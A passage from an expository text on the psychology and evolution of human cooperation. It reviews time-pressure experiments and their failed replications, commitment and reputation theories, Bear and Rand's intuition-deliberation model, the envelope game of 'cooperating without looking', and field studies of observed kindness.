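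The wording of the instructions may matter too. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, Cone and Rand (2014) told some of their 751 players that they were competing against three opponents, and told others that they were deciding how much to contribute to a common project, with the same payoffs. Time pressure increased contributions in the "competition" but not in the "common project". Cone and Rand argue that many online players had learned from experience not to cooperate in the standard game, and that the unfamiliar wording brought back their habit of cooperating. They may be right, but a hypothesis becomes hard to refute if its supporters can explain a missing effect by saying that people knew the game too well.

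### People who miss the deadline

In one of the original experiments by Rand, Greene and Nowak, 48% of the players under time pressure took longer than ten seconds. The researchers left them out of the analysis. This can create an effect where none exists, though it may seem reasonable because these players had not done what the experiment required.

Leaving out people who miss the deadline can make time pressure seem to increase cooperation even when it has no effect. Suppose half of all people naturally decide within ten seconds and contribute 60% of their money, while the other half take longer and contribute 40%, and that time limits don't change what anyone contributes. Everyone told to wait ten seconds can do so, which means they all stay in the analysis and contribute 50% on average. Among those told to decide within ten seconds, the slower half miss the deadline. If the experimenters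 leave them out, the average for this group is 60%, ten percentage points higher than for the delayed group. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, note that slower players do tend to be less cooperative.

Keeping everyone in the analysis, by contrast, can make a real effect look smaller. If half of the people told to hurry did not, an effect of ten points among the others would shrink to five for the whole group. But the comparison is still fair, because the experimenters assigned people to the two groups at random and removed nobody afterwards.

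In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues published 21 replications by different laboratories. About 66% of the hurried players missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who had broken the time limits, hurried players contributed about ten percentage points more than delayed ones. When they included everyone, hurried players contributed 0.4 points less. If time pressure had raised contributions by ten points among the third who met the deadline and had not affected the rest, the overall difference would have been about 3.5 points, so including the players who missed the deadline cannot alone explain why the effect disappeared.

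Isler and colleagues got nearly everyone to keep to the time limits. Their 935 participants, all UK residents, practised using the on-screen slider before the game and knew they would lose their earnings from the game if they broke the limit. In the hurried group, 90% met the deadline. Hurried players took 6.9 seconds on average, and delayed players took 32.9.

Hurried players contributed 7.4 percentage points more than the others when they read short instructions like those in the original experiment. Leaving out the few players who broke the time limits barely changed this difference. When the instructions were longer and more mathematical, hurried players contributed 0.5 points less. Isler and colleagues had expected no effect with these instructions, because they might make everyone reflect.

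This experiment shows that time pressure can appear to increase cooperation even when researchers exclude nobody. But only 314 people read the short instructions, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 15 points. Only 43% of them could say afterwards which contribution would earn the most for themselves and which for the group. Some of the rest may have contributed because they mistakenly thought it would make them money, rather than out of kindness.

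Even if all players meet the deadline, time pressure may not stop them from thinking. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, notes that players can take as long as they like to read the instructions, so they may have made up their minds before the ten seconds begin. He adds that people can reach a first decision almost instantly, so a choice made after several seconds may not be intuitive.

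### Results from many experiments

Besides setting time limits, experimenters discourage deliberation by asking people to remember a string of digits while they choose, tiring them with a demanding task beforehand, or having them write about a time when following their intuition turned out well. In 2016 Rand combined 67 experiments using these and similar methods. He found that encouraging intuition increased cooperation in the 51 experiments where selfishness always paid better, but he found no such effect in the rest, where cooperation might pay.

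In 2020 another team combined 82 experiments, which had 29,315 participants in total. They used only one-shot games in which the players chose at the same time, and they included people who had missed the time limits. The table shows how much encouraging intuition changed cooperation, in percentage points.

| Experiments on cooperation | Effect of encouraging intuition |
|---|---|
| 2016 analysis (the 51 experiments), leaving out people who broke the time limits | +6.1 |
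| 2016 analysis, including them | +4.2 |
| 2020 analysis, all 82 experiments | +2.2 |
| Six experiments that told people to rely on emotion | about +15 |
| The other 76 experiments | +1.0 (could be chance) |
| Time pressure only | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| Experiments with plans registered in advance | +0.8 (could be chance) |

The effect in the 2020 analysis depends on six experiments in which experimenters told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. These supplied only 7% of the data. The other methods of encouraging intuition had no clear effect. If the true effect is only one percentage point, a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

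Rand replied to an early version of this analysis with his own analysis of 91 experiments. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (Costa, Arantes and Keating, 2022) reports that he still found a positive effect in one-shot games after leaving out the experiments that explicitly told people how to decide. He objected that the other team had excluded games in which players take turns, and he expected larger effects when more people kept to the time limits. The other team found that including those games made little difference, and they found no clear sign that effects were larger in experiments where more people followed the instructions.

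In dictator games, people's first impulse doesn't seem to be reliably generous or selfish. Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020), in *Altruism, fast and slow?*, combined 60 experiments on giving. Encouraging intuition made people more selfish in 57% of them and more generous in 43%, but in 78% the effect could have been due to chance. The average effect was −0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. An average near zero could hide opposite effects in different people, so Fromell and colleagues ran a new experiment to check, and found little evidence of this.

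In 2016 Rand and colleagues concluded that intuition makes women more generous but has no such effect on men. In an earlier version of their analysis, Fromell and colleagues found that intuition made men less generous and had no effect on women. Together, these results do not support the claim that people in general are kind by instinct.

In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2024) draws on experiments on cooperation, giving, honesty, reciprocity and moral judgement to argue that intuition favours responses that protect the person deciding. On this account, people intuitively avoid being harmed, dislike having less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when doing so might put themselves at risk. People who decide quickly may therefore act kindly or selfishly, depending on which response seems safer.

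### Telling people to rely on emotion

The six experiments in which participants were told to rely on emotion come closest to testing whether feeling makes people kind. But participants can easily guess the purpose of such an instruction. Someone told to follow her heart may think the experimenter wants her to be nice, and someone told to use her head may think he is warning her not to be gullible. Participants who act on these guesses will change how much they cooperate without any change in their feelings. The purpose of a ten-second limit is harder to guess.

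Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic used a more indirect method in 2007. Before asking people to donate to a hunger charity, they had some solve calculation problems and others answer questions about their feelings, all unrelated to the charity. People who had done the calculations gave less when the appeal named and pictured a single girl. Capraro wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet used such indirect methods to study the kinds of decisions he was reviewing.

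Experimenters can also arouse a feeling towards a particular person, as Batson did with Elaine and Hein did by showing participants someone in pain. We can learn more about feeling from these methods than from a time limit, because a person in a hurry has no particular reason to feel sorry for the other players.

People's own accounts also connect feeling with kindness. Cone and Rand cite an analysis of what players wrote about their decisions in economic games. It found that players who expressed positive emotion cooperated more, and that those who wrote about restraining themselves were more selfish. Cone and Rand also cite interviews in which people who had risked their lives to save strangers overwhelmingly said they had acted without thinking. These accounts are worth taking seriously, but people gave them after the event. A rescuer may not remember what he was thinking, and someone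 who has just been generous may feel good because of it.

### Quick habits and slow kindness

Even if time pressure had reliably made people more generous, they might have been acting from habit, as the social heuristics hypothesis itself assumes, rather than from feeling. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand showed how easily such a habit can form. In their experiment, as Rand and Kraft-Todd describe it, people first played either long repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which cooperation paid, or short ones, in which it did not. These games affected how people then played one-shot games, but only if they tended to rely on rules of thumb. People who pick up a cooperative habit by playing for money have not necessarily become fonder of one another.

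The speed of a decision also depends on its difficulty. People tend to choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when they are torn, so a thoroughly selfish person may refuse to give as quickly as a generous person agrees to. Costa and colleagues describe a study of repeated games in which people cooperated faster than they defected when those around them were cooperative, and defected faster when those around them were not.

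Costa and colleagues also had 112 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Time pressure seemed to favour cooperation in the first 50 rounds, and cooperation declined as the game went on. The students may have cooperated out of habit at first and then learned that it did not benefit them, an explanation that again requires no change of feeling.

Slow decisions need not be selfish either. The social heuristics hypothesis assumes that people who stop to think will look for the most profitable choice. But when Isler and colleagues made players wait, the players contributed more than half of their money on average. Some of them may have used the time to consider what would be fair, or what the others would gain. The effective altruists described earlier also think carefully about giving, so that they can help others more.

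In the time-pressure experiments, neither hurrying people nor giving them time to think greatly reduces their contributions on average. This helps rule out the idea that ordinary people are kind on impulse but become selfish as soon as they see the cost, since time to think should then make them give much less. It also helps rule out the idea that they are selfish by instinct and have to restrain themselves to be kind, since hurrying them should then reduce what they give. Part of the reason for these results may be that many players misunderstand the game, and half a minute of thought does not help them.

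The brain scans suggest that people value giving even when they cannot expect a return, because regions involved in valuing things respond when they give. This makes it less likely that people are generous in anonymous games only because they mistakenly expect to benefit. The scans do not show whether the giver feels pleasure, guilt or pity, or is acting from habit. To find that out, researchers need to change what the giver feels about the other person, as Batson and Hein did, and see whether the giver helps more.

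## Why evolution and learning put feelings in the place of calculation

Several theorists have tried to explain why natural selection didn't make everyone calculate when to be kind instead of acting on feeling. A person who calculated well could return favours when this would bring her more help, keep promises when breaking them would harm her reputation, and suit herself the rest of the time. She would seem to do better than someone who acts on feeling, and natural selection favours whatever succeeds. Some theorists argue that working out what is in one's interest takes effort, and that one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Others argue that people who calculate lose the trust of those around them.

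### Emotions that regulate the exchange of favours

Robert Trivers gave emotions a large part in his 1971 theory of reciprocal altruism, treating gratitude, guilt and anger as evolved responses to the ways an exchange of favours can break down. Suppose Ann spends a Saturday helping her neighbour Ben move house. Gratitude makes Ben want to help her later, and he feels more of it if her help was valuable to him or took her a lot of time or effort. If he then refuses to drive her to the hospital, anger stops her from continuing to help him, and it may frighten him into treating her better. Guilt leads him to apologise and make amends before she gives up on him. Their feelings work much like tit for tat with room for apologies, without either of them keeping track of favours.

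This shows how feelings could replace calculation, but not why they would work better. If Ben could see that losing Ann's help would be worse for him than apologising, he would apologise without feeling guilty. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) quotes a passage in which Trivers imagines someone who makes amends purely out of self-interest. Trivers thought that others should distrust such a person, because the same reasoning may lead him to cheat when nobody is likely to find out, or when the person he cheats is unlikely to survive. Ann is therefore safer with a neighbour who really feels guilty. If she can tell the difference, the guilty neighbour benefits too, because she will go on helping him.

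### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He was interested in cases where a selfish person would gain by making a promise, but nobody would believe it.

Suppose Ann wants to open a second shop in a distant town and needs a manager. If she hires Ben and he is honest, each of them gains $1,000 a month. If he steals from the till, he gains $1,500 and she loses $500, and she will never find out why the shop is doing badly. If she hires nobody, neither of them gains anything. Ben can promise to be honest, but if he cares only about money, Ann can work out that he will steal. So she does not hire him, and he misses out on the $1,000 a month that an honest manager would have gained.

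If Ben would feel so guilty about stealing that the extra $500 wouldn't be worth it, he will be honest and Ann can safely hire him. He ends up richer because his guilt makes him safe to hire, even though it stops him from taking the most profitable option. Frank explained anger in a similar way. Suing a thief over a $50 coat might cost a shopkeeper $200 in time and fees, so a calculating shopkeeper would let the matter drop, and thieves who knew this would rob him again. They would avoid a shopkeeper they knew would be angry enough to sue anyway.

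Frank's argument works only if other people can detect the emotion. If Ann cannot distinguish a guilt-prone applicant from a thief who imitates one, she will hire both equally often. Thieves will then earn $1,500 a month and honest managers $1,000, so selection will tend to eliminate guilt. Suppose instead that she judges each applicant correctly with probability q and hires only those she thinks are honest. An honest applicant can then expect to earn $1,000 × q, and a thief $1,500 × (1 − q). Honesty pays better if q is above 60%, so Ann's judgement does not have to be perfect. Frank expected some thieves to survive in any case, because people who meet hardly any thieves stop bothering to check.

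It is less clear that people's emotional displays are reliable enough to show who will cooperate. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* found that contestants who started laughing with their opponents were more likely to cooperate with them. But a defector can laugh as easily as a cooperator, so it is hard to see what would keep this signal reliable. People also have better evidence than facial expressions. According to the review *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, the most immediate cue to whether someone will cooperate is whether she has done so before, and people strongly prefer partners with a cooperative record. Ann could learn a good deal about Ben by calling his last employer, but not whether he had been honest out of guilt or prudence.

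Hoffman and colleagues cite studies suggesting that emotions related to love are visible and hard to fake, and that people rely on them when deciding whether to cooperate. They also report an objection to Frank's theory that would apply even if people were better at detecting feelings. People could have evolved to feel loyal only until a large enough temptation comes along, so even if Ben's loyalty is sincere today, Ann could learn little from it about what he will do later.

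### The cheaper mistake

In 2011, Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby offered an explanation that does not require anyone to detect emotions. People can rarely be certain that they will never see a stranger again. They may waste some kindness by treating a one-off encounter as the start of a relationship, or lose all the benefits of a relationship by treating its first encounter as a one-off. If the second mistake is much more harmful, selection should favour people who are generous even when an encounter looks like a one-off.

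The prisoner's dilemma from earlier shows how large the difference can be. With a 90% chance of another round, Ann earned $30 on average by cooperating with a partner who followed the grim trigger, and $14 by defecting. If she mistakes this game for a one-shot game and defects, she loses $16. If she cooperates in a game that has only one round, she gets $3 instead of $5 and loses $2. She should therefore cooperate if she thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the game is repeated, even if she is 85% sure that she will never see Ben again. *Predictable and predictive emotions* connects this reasoning with sayings such as "you always meet twice in a lifetime".

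The argument depends heavily on how forgiving Ben is. Under the grim trigger, Ben punishes one defection for ever, so a cautious start costs Ann a lot. If he plays tit for tat instead, Ann can defect in the first round, discover that there is a second, and cooperate from then on. She gets $5, then nothing while Ben retaliates, and then $3 a round, which comes to $29.30 on average. Caution costs her only 70 cents, less than the $2 she would lose by being generous in a one-shot game. She should now cooperate in the first round only if she is at least 74% sure that the game is repeated. Because people often forgive a cool first meeting, Delton and colleagues' explanation applies mainly to relationships that are hard to repair.

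It also has to assume that people keep some doubt, or act as if they do, even when an experimenter tells them plainly that they will play only once and anonymously. Yet people do adjust to such information. Reuben and Suetens found that players who could make a separate choice for the last round cooperated much less in it.

This argument also doesn't explain why people have feelings at all. A perfect calculator with Ann's doubts would also cooperate, because cooperating has the better expected outcome. An explanation of why evolution would replace calculation with an impulse has to include what is wrong with calculating each time.

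### Agents that can pay to think

Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, built a model in which thinking reduces an agent's payoff. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, restate and extend the model. Agents meet in pairs, and each can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. A fraction p of the encounters have future consequences, such as retaliation or a damaged reputation, and the rest are one-shot.

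In a one-shot encounter, an agent always does better by defecting. In an encounter with consequences, an agent who exploits a cooperator gains nothing in the long run, so the best response to cooperation is to cooperate. Bear and Rand simplify the model by assuming that if only one agent cooperates in such an encounter, both end up with zero.

Each agent has an automatic response, which is the same in both kinds of encounter because the agent does not know which kind it is in. It can find out by deliberating, and then choose accordingly. Deliberating takes time and attention that the agent could have used elsewhere. The amount varies from one encounter to the next and is equally likely to be anything between zero and a maximum, d. Evolution shapes the agent's automatic response, what it does after deliberating, and the most time and attention it will give to deliberating.

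Evolution can lead to either of two strategies. The "intuitive defector" always defects and never deliberates. The "dual-process cooperator" cooperates automatically, but if deliberating takes little enough effort, it deliberates and switches to defection when the encounter turns out to be one-shot.

A population of intuitive defectors is always stable, because a lone cooperator would have nobody to cooperate with. For dual-process cooperation to be stable, automatic cooperation has to pay on average. Among cooperators, an agent that cooperates automatically gains b − c in each encounter with consequences and wastes c in each one-shot encounter. It does better than an automatic defector if

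p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c/b.

If cooperating gives the partner 4 units and takes 1 from the cooperator, dual-process cooperation is stable only when p, the share of encounters with future consequences, is above a quarter. Just above that point, always defecting is also stable. To decide which strategy selection favours, Bear and Rand compare what each would earn in a population split equally between the two. If deliberating uses up at most 1 unit, selection favours the dual-process cooperator once p reaches about 30%.

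A dual-process cooperator gains from deliberating only in one-shot encounters, where it can avoid the cost c of cooperating. These encounters make up a fraction 1 − p of the total, so it deliberates only when the cost of deliberating is at most c(1 − p). The table shows what this implies for the same payoffs.

| Encounters with future consequences | Strategy that selection favours | How often it deliberates | How often it cooperates in one-shot encounters |
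|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Intuitive defector | Never | Never |
| 40% | Dual-process cooperator | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | Dual-process cooperator | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | Dual-process cooperator | 20% | 80% |

The agents are kindest to strangers where most encounters have consequences, because checking for exceptions is then rarely worthwhile. This expresses the social heuristics hypothesis mathematically and gives a reason why the habit of kindness would evolve.

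Bear and colleagues later allowed for errors in deliberation. If people who deliberate misidentify one encounter in ten, and most encounters have consequences, the favoured strategy is to always cooperate without deliberating, because the risk of mistakenly defecting on someone who will retaliate is too great. Delton and colleagues had reasoned the same way.

Bear and colleagues also allowed the automatic response to depend on an unreliable hunch about whether an encounter has consequences. Agents can use the hunch without penalty, but they sometimes do better to ignore it. Suppose that 60% of encounters have consequences and hunches are right three times out of four. When an agent has a hunch that an encounter has no consequences, there is still a one-in-three chance that it does. If an agent gives up 1 to cooperate and gains 4 when the encounter has consequences, cooperating is worthwhile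 whenever that chance is above one in four, so the agent should cooperate despite the hunch. Bear and colleagues found that selection favours cooperating in every encounter when those with consequences are common enough. A person who is nice to everyone may therefore have an advantage over someone who tries to guess which people matter, even if the guesses are usually right.

Learning can have the same effect as evolution. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) placed agents in a network and let each repeat the ways of deciding and acting that had worked best for it in the past. Intuitive defection again won when repeated encounters were rare, and dual-process cooperation won when they were common. A habit of kindness could therefore form within one lifetime in someone who mostly meets the same people again.

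### Replies to the model

In Bear and Rand's model, selection never favours "dual-process defectors", agents who defect automatically but switch to cooperation if they deliberate and discover that the encounter has consequences. Jagau and van Veelen showed in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) that this result depends on the distribution of the effort needed to deliberate. With other distributions, dual-process defectors can also evolve.

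A simple case shows why the distribution matters. Cooperating still gives the partner 4 and takes 1 from the cooperator, and 20% of encounters have consequences. If everyone's automatic response is to defect, an agent gains from deliberating only when its partner deliberates too, because otherwise the partner defects. When both deliberate, each gains 3 in the 20% of encounters that have consequences, an average of 0.6 per encounter.

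Suppose first that the effort of deliberating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that everyone deliberates when it is below 0.5. A partner then deliberates half the time, so deliberating is worth 0.3 on average. Agents should therefore deliberate only when the effort is below 0.3. But partners will then deliberate only 30% of the time, which reduces the value of deliberating to 0.18, and so on until nobody deliberates. Now suppose that the effort is 0.1 in 80% of encounters and 2 in the rest. If everyone deliberates when the effort is 0.1, deliberating is worth 0.48, so the habit is stable among these agents, who are selfish on impulse and cooperate after thinking.

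Nobody knows how the time and effort that thinking required varied among our ancestors, so we cannot use the theory to predict which impulse people should have. The time-pressure experiments do not settle the question either, since hurrying people did not make them more cooperative overall in the replications that Bouwmeester (2017) reported.

Kristian Myrseth and Conny Wollbrant argued in 2016 that Bear and Rand's model leaves out real altruism. Its agents deliberate only to find out what benefits them most. They cannot stop to think, see that a stranger needs help, and decide that helping is worth a loss to themselves.

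The objection is less serious for the automatic response. The model's payoffs are part of the ultimate explanation and don't specify a motive, so a person who automatically helps strangers might do so because she feels sorry for them. But it is a strong objection to the model's account of deliberation. Some people, such as effective altruists, think carefully in order to help others more, and a model in which deliberation serves only self-interest cannot explain them.

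### The envelope game

Bear and Rand's agents avoid thinking because it takes time and attention. According to Hoffman and colleagues, people have a reason to avoid thinking even when it takes neither, because others can see them do it. In their example, you ask a colleague to proofread a paper. You would be impressed if she agreed immediately, and a little wary if she first asked how many pages it had.

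They study this with the envelope game. In each round, Ann receives a sealed envelope with the amount she would get by defecting written inside. She can open it or leave it shut, and then she cooperates or defects. Ben sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. If he does, there is another round with probability w.

If Ann cooperates, she gets a and Ben gets b. If she defects, she gets the amount in the envelope, which is a low temptation (c₁) with probability p and a high one (c₂) otherwise, while Ben gets d, which is negative. Hoffman and colleagues assume that

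- c₂ > c₁ > a > 0, so Ann always gains in the current round by defecting;
- b > 0 > d, so cooperation helps Ben and defection harms him;
- p > 1/2, so high temptations are the less common kind;
- pb + (1 − p)d < 0, so Ben would rather have no relationship than one with an Ann who defects whenever the temptation is high.

Suppose that Ann and Ben each get 1 when Ann cooperates, and that Ben loses 10 when she defects. The temptation is 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 20 in the tenth. Each time Ben continues, there is an 80% chance of another round. If Ann always cooperates and Ben always continues, the relationship lasts five rounds on average, and each of them gets an average total of 5. The table gives Ann's average total, followed by Ben's.

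| | Ben leaves if Ann looks | Ben leaves if Ann defects | Ben always leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Ann looks and always cooperates | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Ann looks and cooperates only if the temptation is low | 2.9, −0.1 | 10.4, −0.4 | 2.9, −0.1 |
| Ann always defects | 3.8, −10 | 3.8, −10 | 3.8, −10 |

A pair of strategies is stable, or in game theorists' terms a Nash equilibrium, if neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose Ben leaves if Ann looks. If she opens the envelope, the relationship is over anyway, so she might as well defect and take whatever is inside. This is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 on average. Leaving the envelope shut and cooperating is worth 5. Ben has no reason to change either, because he also gets 5. Cooperating without looking is therefore stable. In general it is stable if

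a/(1 − w) ≥ pc₁ + (1 − p)c₂.

Now suppose that Ben doesn't mind if Ann looks and leaves only if she defects. Most of the time she finds a temptation of 2 and cooperates, because the relationship is worth more. But sooner or later she finds a 20. Defecting brings her 20 at once, and cooperating brings her a relationship worth 5, so she defects. Ben can foresee this, and the one large betrayal will cost him more than he gains from all her small favours. Cooperation after looking is stable only if the relationship is worth more than the highest temptation:

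a/(1 − w) ≥ c₂.

In this example 5 is well below 20, so the condition fails. For someone who has looked, the relationship must be worth more than the largest temptation, but for someone who hasn't, it only has to be worth more than the average one. With these payoffs, cooperation requires at least a 95% chance of another round if Ann looks, but only about 74% if she doesn't. When the chance is between those two figures, Ann can keep Ben's trust only by not finding out what she is giving up.

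Whatever the payoffs are, it is stable for Ann to always defect and Ben to always leave. If Ben expects Ann to defect, he should leave at once, and if he is going to leave, Ann should take what she can by defecting.

Ben's objection to looking also depends on how badly a betrayal would hurt him. If he lost 5 instead of 10, an Ann who defected only at high temptations would still be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 a round to him, so he could accept her looking. Hoffman and colleagues use this to explain why people don't mind calculation in some relationships. For example, you needn't mind a business partner calculating if he would lose far more by ending a long partnership than he could gain by cutting you out of one deal.

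### Learning not to look

Few people work out equilibria before agreeing to help a friend. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that evolution or experience has given people a feeling that looking is wrong. To test whether this could happen, they simulated two populations, one playing Ann's part and one playing Ben's. Strategies spread in proportion to how much they earned. Their equations also describe some kinds of learning by reinforcement and by imitating successful people. For each of 50 values of a, they started the populations from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies and ran them for 1,000 generations.

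Populations settled into three patterns. In one, those playing Ann always defected and most of those playing Ben always left. In another, everyone playing Ann cooperated without looking. In the third, everyone playing Ann cooperated, though only some looked, and those playing Ben left only in response to defection. Each pattern was stable under the same conditions as the corresponding equilibrium. Cooperation without looking can therefore spread among agents that do not understand why it benefits them.

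Cooperating without looking works only if enough partners object to looking. With the payoffs in the table, at least 72% of them must leave someone who looks. Otherwise, a player gains by looking and defecting when the temptation is high. This seems precarious, because when nobody looks, a partner who would object to looking earns no more than one who would object only to defection. Hoffman and colleagues reply that even a small chance that someone will look gives partners a reason to watch for it.

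Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, show that the players need not meet again. In their version, Ben decides whether to deal with Ann after seeing whether she has looked at the temptation but before she acts. Suppose, as before, that cooperating gives each of them 1 and Ben loses 10 if she betrays him, but the temptation is now either 0 or 5. If Ann looks, she will defect whenever the temptation is 5. If she doesn't look, she will cooperate as long as the average temptation is no more than 1, which requires it to be 0 at least 80% of the time. If it is 0 more than about 91% of the time, Ben will risk dealing with her even if she looks. Between 80% and 91%, he will deal with her only if she hasn't looked.

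The benefits of cooperation can explain why Ann turns down 5 for Ben's sake, even though she will never meet him again. If she were the kind of person who checked, Ben would not have dealt with her in the first place. Someone who saw only the end of the game might miss this. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated the game with players who imitated others according to their success, and cooperation without looking emerged there too.

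The envelope game avoids the objection to Frank's theory because Ben can see in every round whether Ann has looked, so he doesn't have to assume that her present loyalty will last. But he has to be sure that she can't look in secret. Hoffman and colleagues think this is often realistic, because people have to ask questions to learn how much they would give up by helping, and because deliberation slows their responses, widens their pupils and raises their heart rate. Still, Ann could easily find out how long a paper was before anybody asked her to proofread it.

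The model fits some familiar facts about friendship. Hoffman and colleagues cite experiments in which people helped a stranger more after receiving a gift from him, but did not help a friend more after the same gift. Other research has found that people take offence when a close friend repays a kindness immediately, but not when a stranger does. If friends help each other without first considering how much the help will demand of them, a single favour should not change how much they help, and a prompt repayment suggests that someone is keeping track of favours. The same reasoning may explain why proposing a prenuptial agreement can damage an engagement.

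People can also be trusted when they consider how much they would sacrifice by helping. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model with two norms that can each sustain cooperation through reputation. Under the rigid norm, people must contribute whatever their circumstances. Under the flexible norm, others excuse and continue to trust someone who seems to have failed to contribute because of hardship. A friend who cannot help because her child is ill has considered the sacrifice, and most people would not hold it against her.

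### Whether people avoid checking the cost

The envelope game predicts that observers will trust people more if they help without calculating. In a study by Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro (2013), participants read about people who had returned lost wallets and judged those who had done so without hesitating more favourably. The participants were judging people in a story and had no money at stake.

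In Gambetta and Przepiorka's *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (2014), participants played for real money. They first chose between a generous and a mean split in a dictator game. Some knew that they would play a trust game next and that their choice might matter in it, while others did not. Generosity won more trust from other players when the generous participant had not known that it might help her, and when they could be sure that she was telling the truth about it. Participants who had chosen the mean split lied about it when they could, and then proved untrustworthy.

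The model also implies that people should avoid calculating when others can see them do it. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested this. In one, participants could check exactly how much it would cost to help before deciding. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating if others could see how they decided. Other participants trusted the uncalculating helpers more, and these helpers were in fact more trustworthy. Jordan and colleagues concluded that people help in this way partly to signal that they can be trusted, not only to save mental effort.

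A later attempt to repeat this work failed. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated one important result from each of 26 papers reporting online experiments in a leading journal. Jordan and colleagues' paper was one of two that they picked at random. The replication had 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original, but found no statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, and its effect size differed significantly from the original. Twelve of the 26 replications, including this one, found no statistically significant effect in the predicted direction.

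The replication is much larger than the original, so it deserves more weight on the result that it tested. Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one of the paper's several findings, so the replication does not refute the others. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* gives some independent support to the idea that observers trust people who help without calculating. Its hypotheses were registered in advance, and the effect did not extend to people who punished others without calculating. Hoffman and colleagues describe anger as "punishing without looking", but they suggest that its benefit is deterring future wrongdoing, which it could do without making anyone more trusted.

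Even if Jordan and colleagues were right about how people behave when others are watching, that behavior would not show that feeling had replaced calculation. Someone who checks the cost of helping in private but not in front of witnesses is managing her reputation, because she has thought about how checking will look. A partner who knew this would have little reason to trust her when she faced a large temptation. If concern or guilt keeps her from considering the cost at all, she should be no more likely to check it when alone.

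## What each account predicts, and which predictions hold

A woman might return a wallet out of pity or to protect her reputation. To find out which, researchers have to change the situation, for example by removing the colleague who is watching or putting more money in the wallet. The table lists how people with a single motive should behave when only one thing changes.

| What changes | Pleasure or guilt | Concern for the other person | Habit | Explicit calculation |
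|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see | Kindness continues | Kindness continues | Kindness continues at first | Kindness stops |
| More money is at stake | People give about the same share | The share depends on how much the other person needs | Little change | Kindness stops when keeping the money is worth more than a good name |
| Both players know which round is the last | Kindness continues | Kindness continues | Kindness continues at first | Kindness stops in the last round or earlier |
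| People can avoid the request | Those who enjoy giving welcome it, and those who feel guilty avoid it | People do not avoid it | Little change | People avoid it if refusing would look bad |
| There is a small fine or payment | It may replace the guilt or spoil the pleasure | Little change | Little change | People do slightly more of whatever pays |
| The person in need is vivid | Some increase | Large increase | Little change | No change |
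| People move to a new setting | Kindness continues | Kindness continues | Old behaviour persists, then adjusts | Behaviour adjusts at once |

The predictions about stakes follow from the models described earlier. A donor who gives only for the warm glow gives a fixed share of her income, so she gives twice as much if her income doubles. If every sum in Ben's trust game doubles, including the amount Ann expects, his guilt at disappointing her also doubles and he makes the same choice. But someone who values her reputation at $50 will give up $40 to protect it but not $60, unless keeping the larger sum would also do more damage to her reputation.

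The last-round experiments described earlier mostly favour calculation, because few people cooperate when they know a round is the last. Testing the predictions in the other rows requires other evidence.

### Real observers and pictures of eyes

People are often kinder when others can see them. In *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment*, Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) worked with a California electricity company that wanted to prevent blackouts by restricting people's air conditioners when demand was very high. Joining the scheme slightly inconvenienced a household but helped everyone on the grid, as in a public goods game. The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually beside the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for residents' names and unit numbers, and others asked only for a code that neighbours could not recognise.

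The experiment covered 1,408 residents. When the sheet was anonymous, 3.0% signed up, and when neighbours could see the names, 8.8% did. Being seen mattered more to owners, who were likely to keep the same neighbours, than to renters. Sign-ups rose from 2.4% to 9.9% among owners but only from 4.5% to 5.9% among renters, an increase that could be due to chance. Owners and renters also differ in other ways, but the pattern held when the researchers controlled for ethnicity, missed payments and past electricity use.

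This is strong evidence that reputation matters, but it does not show that anyone calculated what a good reputation would bring them. A resident may be acting on a feeling about her reputation, signing because she would be embarrassed if her neighbours noticed that her name was missing.

Some researchers have claimed that even a picture of eyes makes people kinder. If so, people would be responding automatically, because anyone who thought about it would realize that a picture can't see them. Early experiments supported the claim. In one, members of a university department paid more into an honesty box for their coffee when a picture of eyes was nearby.

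Later results have been weaker. In *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, Raihani and Bshary (2012) gave 388 people online 50 cents each to divide with a stranger. Those who saw eyes gave 15 cents on average, those who saw no picture gave 17, and those who saw flowers gave 19. The eyes made no detectable difference. Raihani and Bshary suggest the pictures do not affect people at their own computers because they know nobody is watching. The participants still gave away about a third of their money, which a person concerned only with reputation would have kept.

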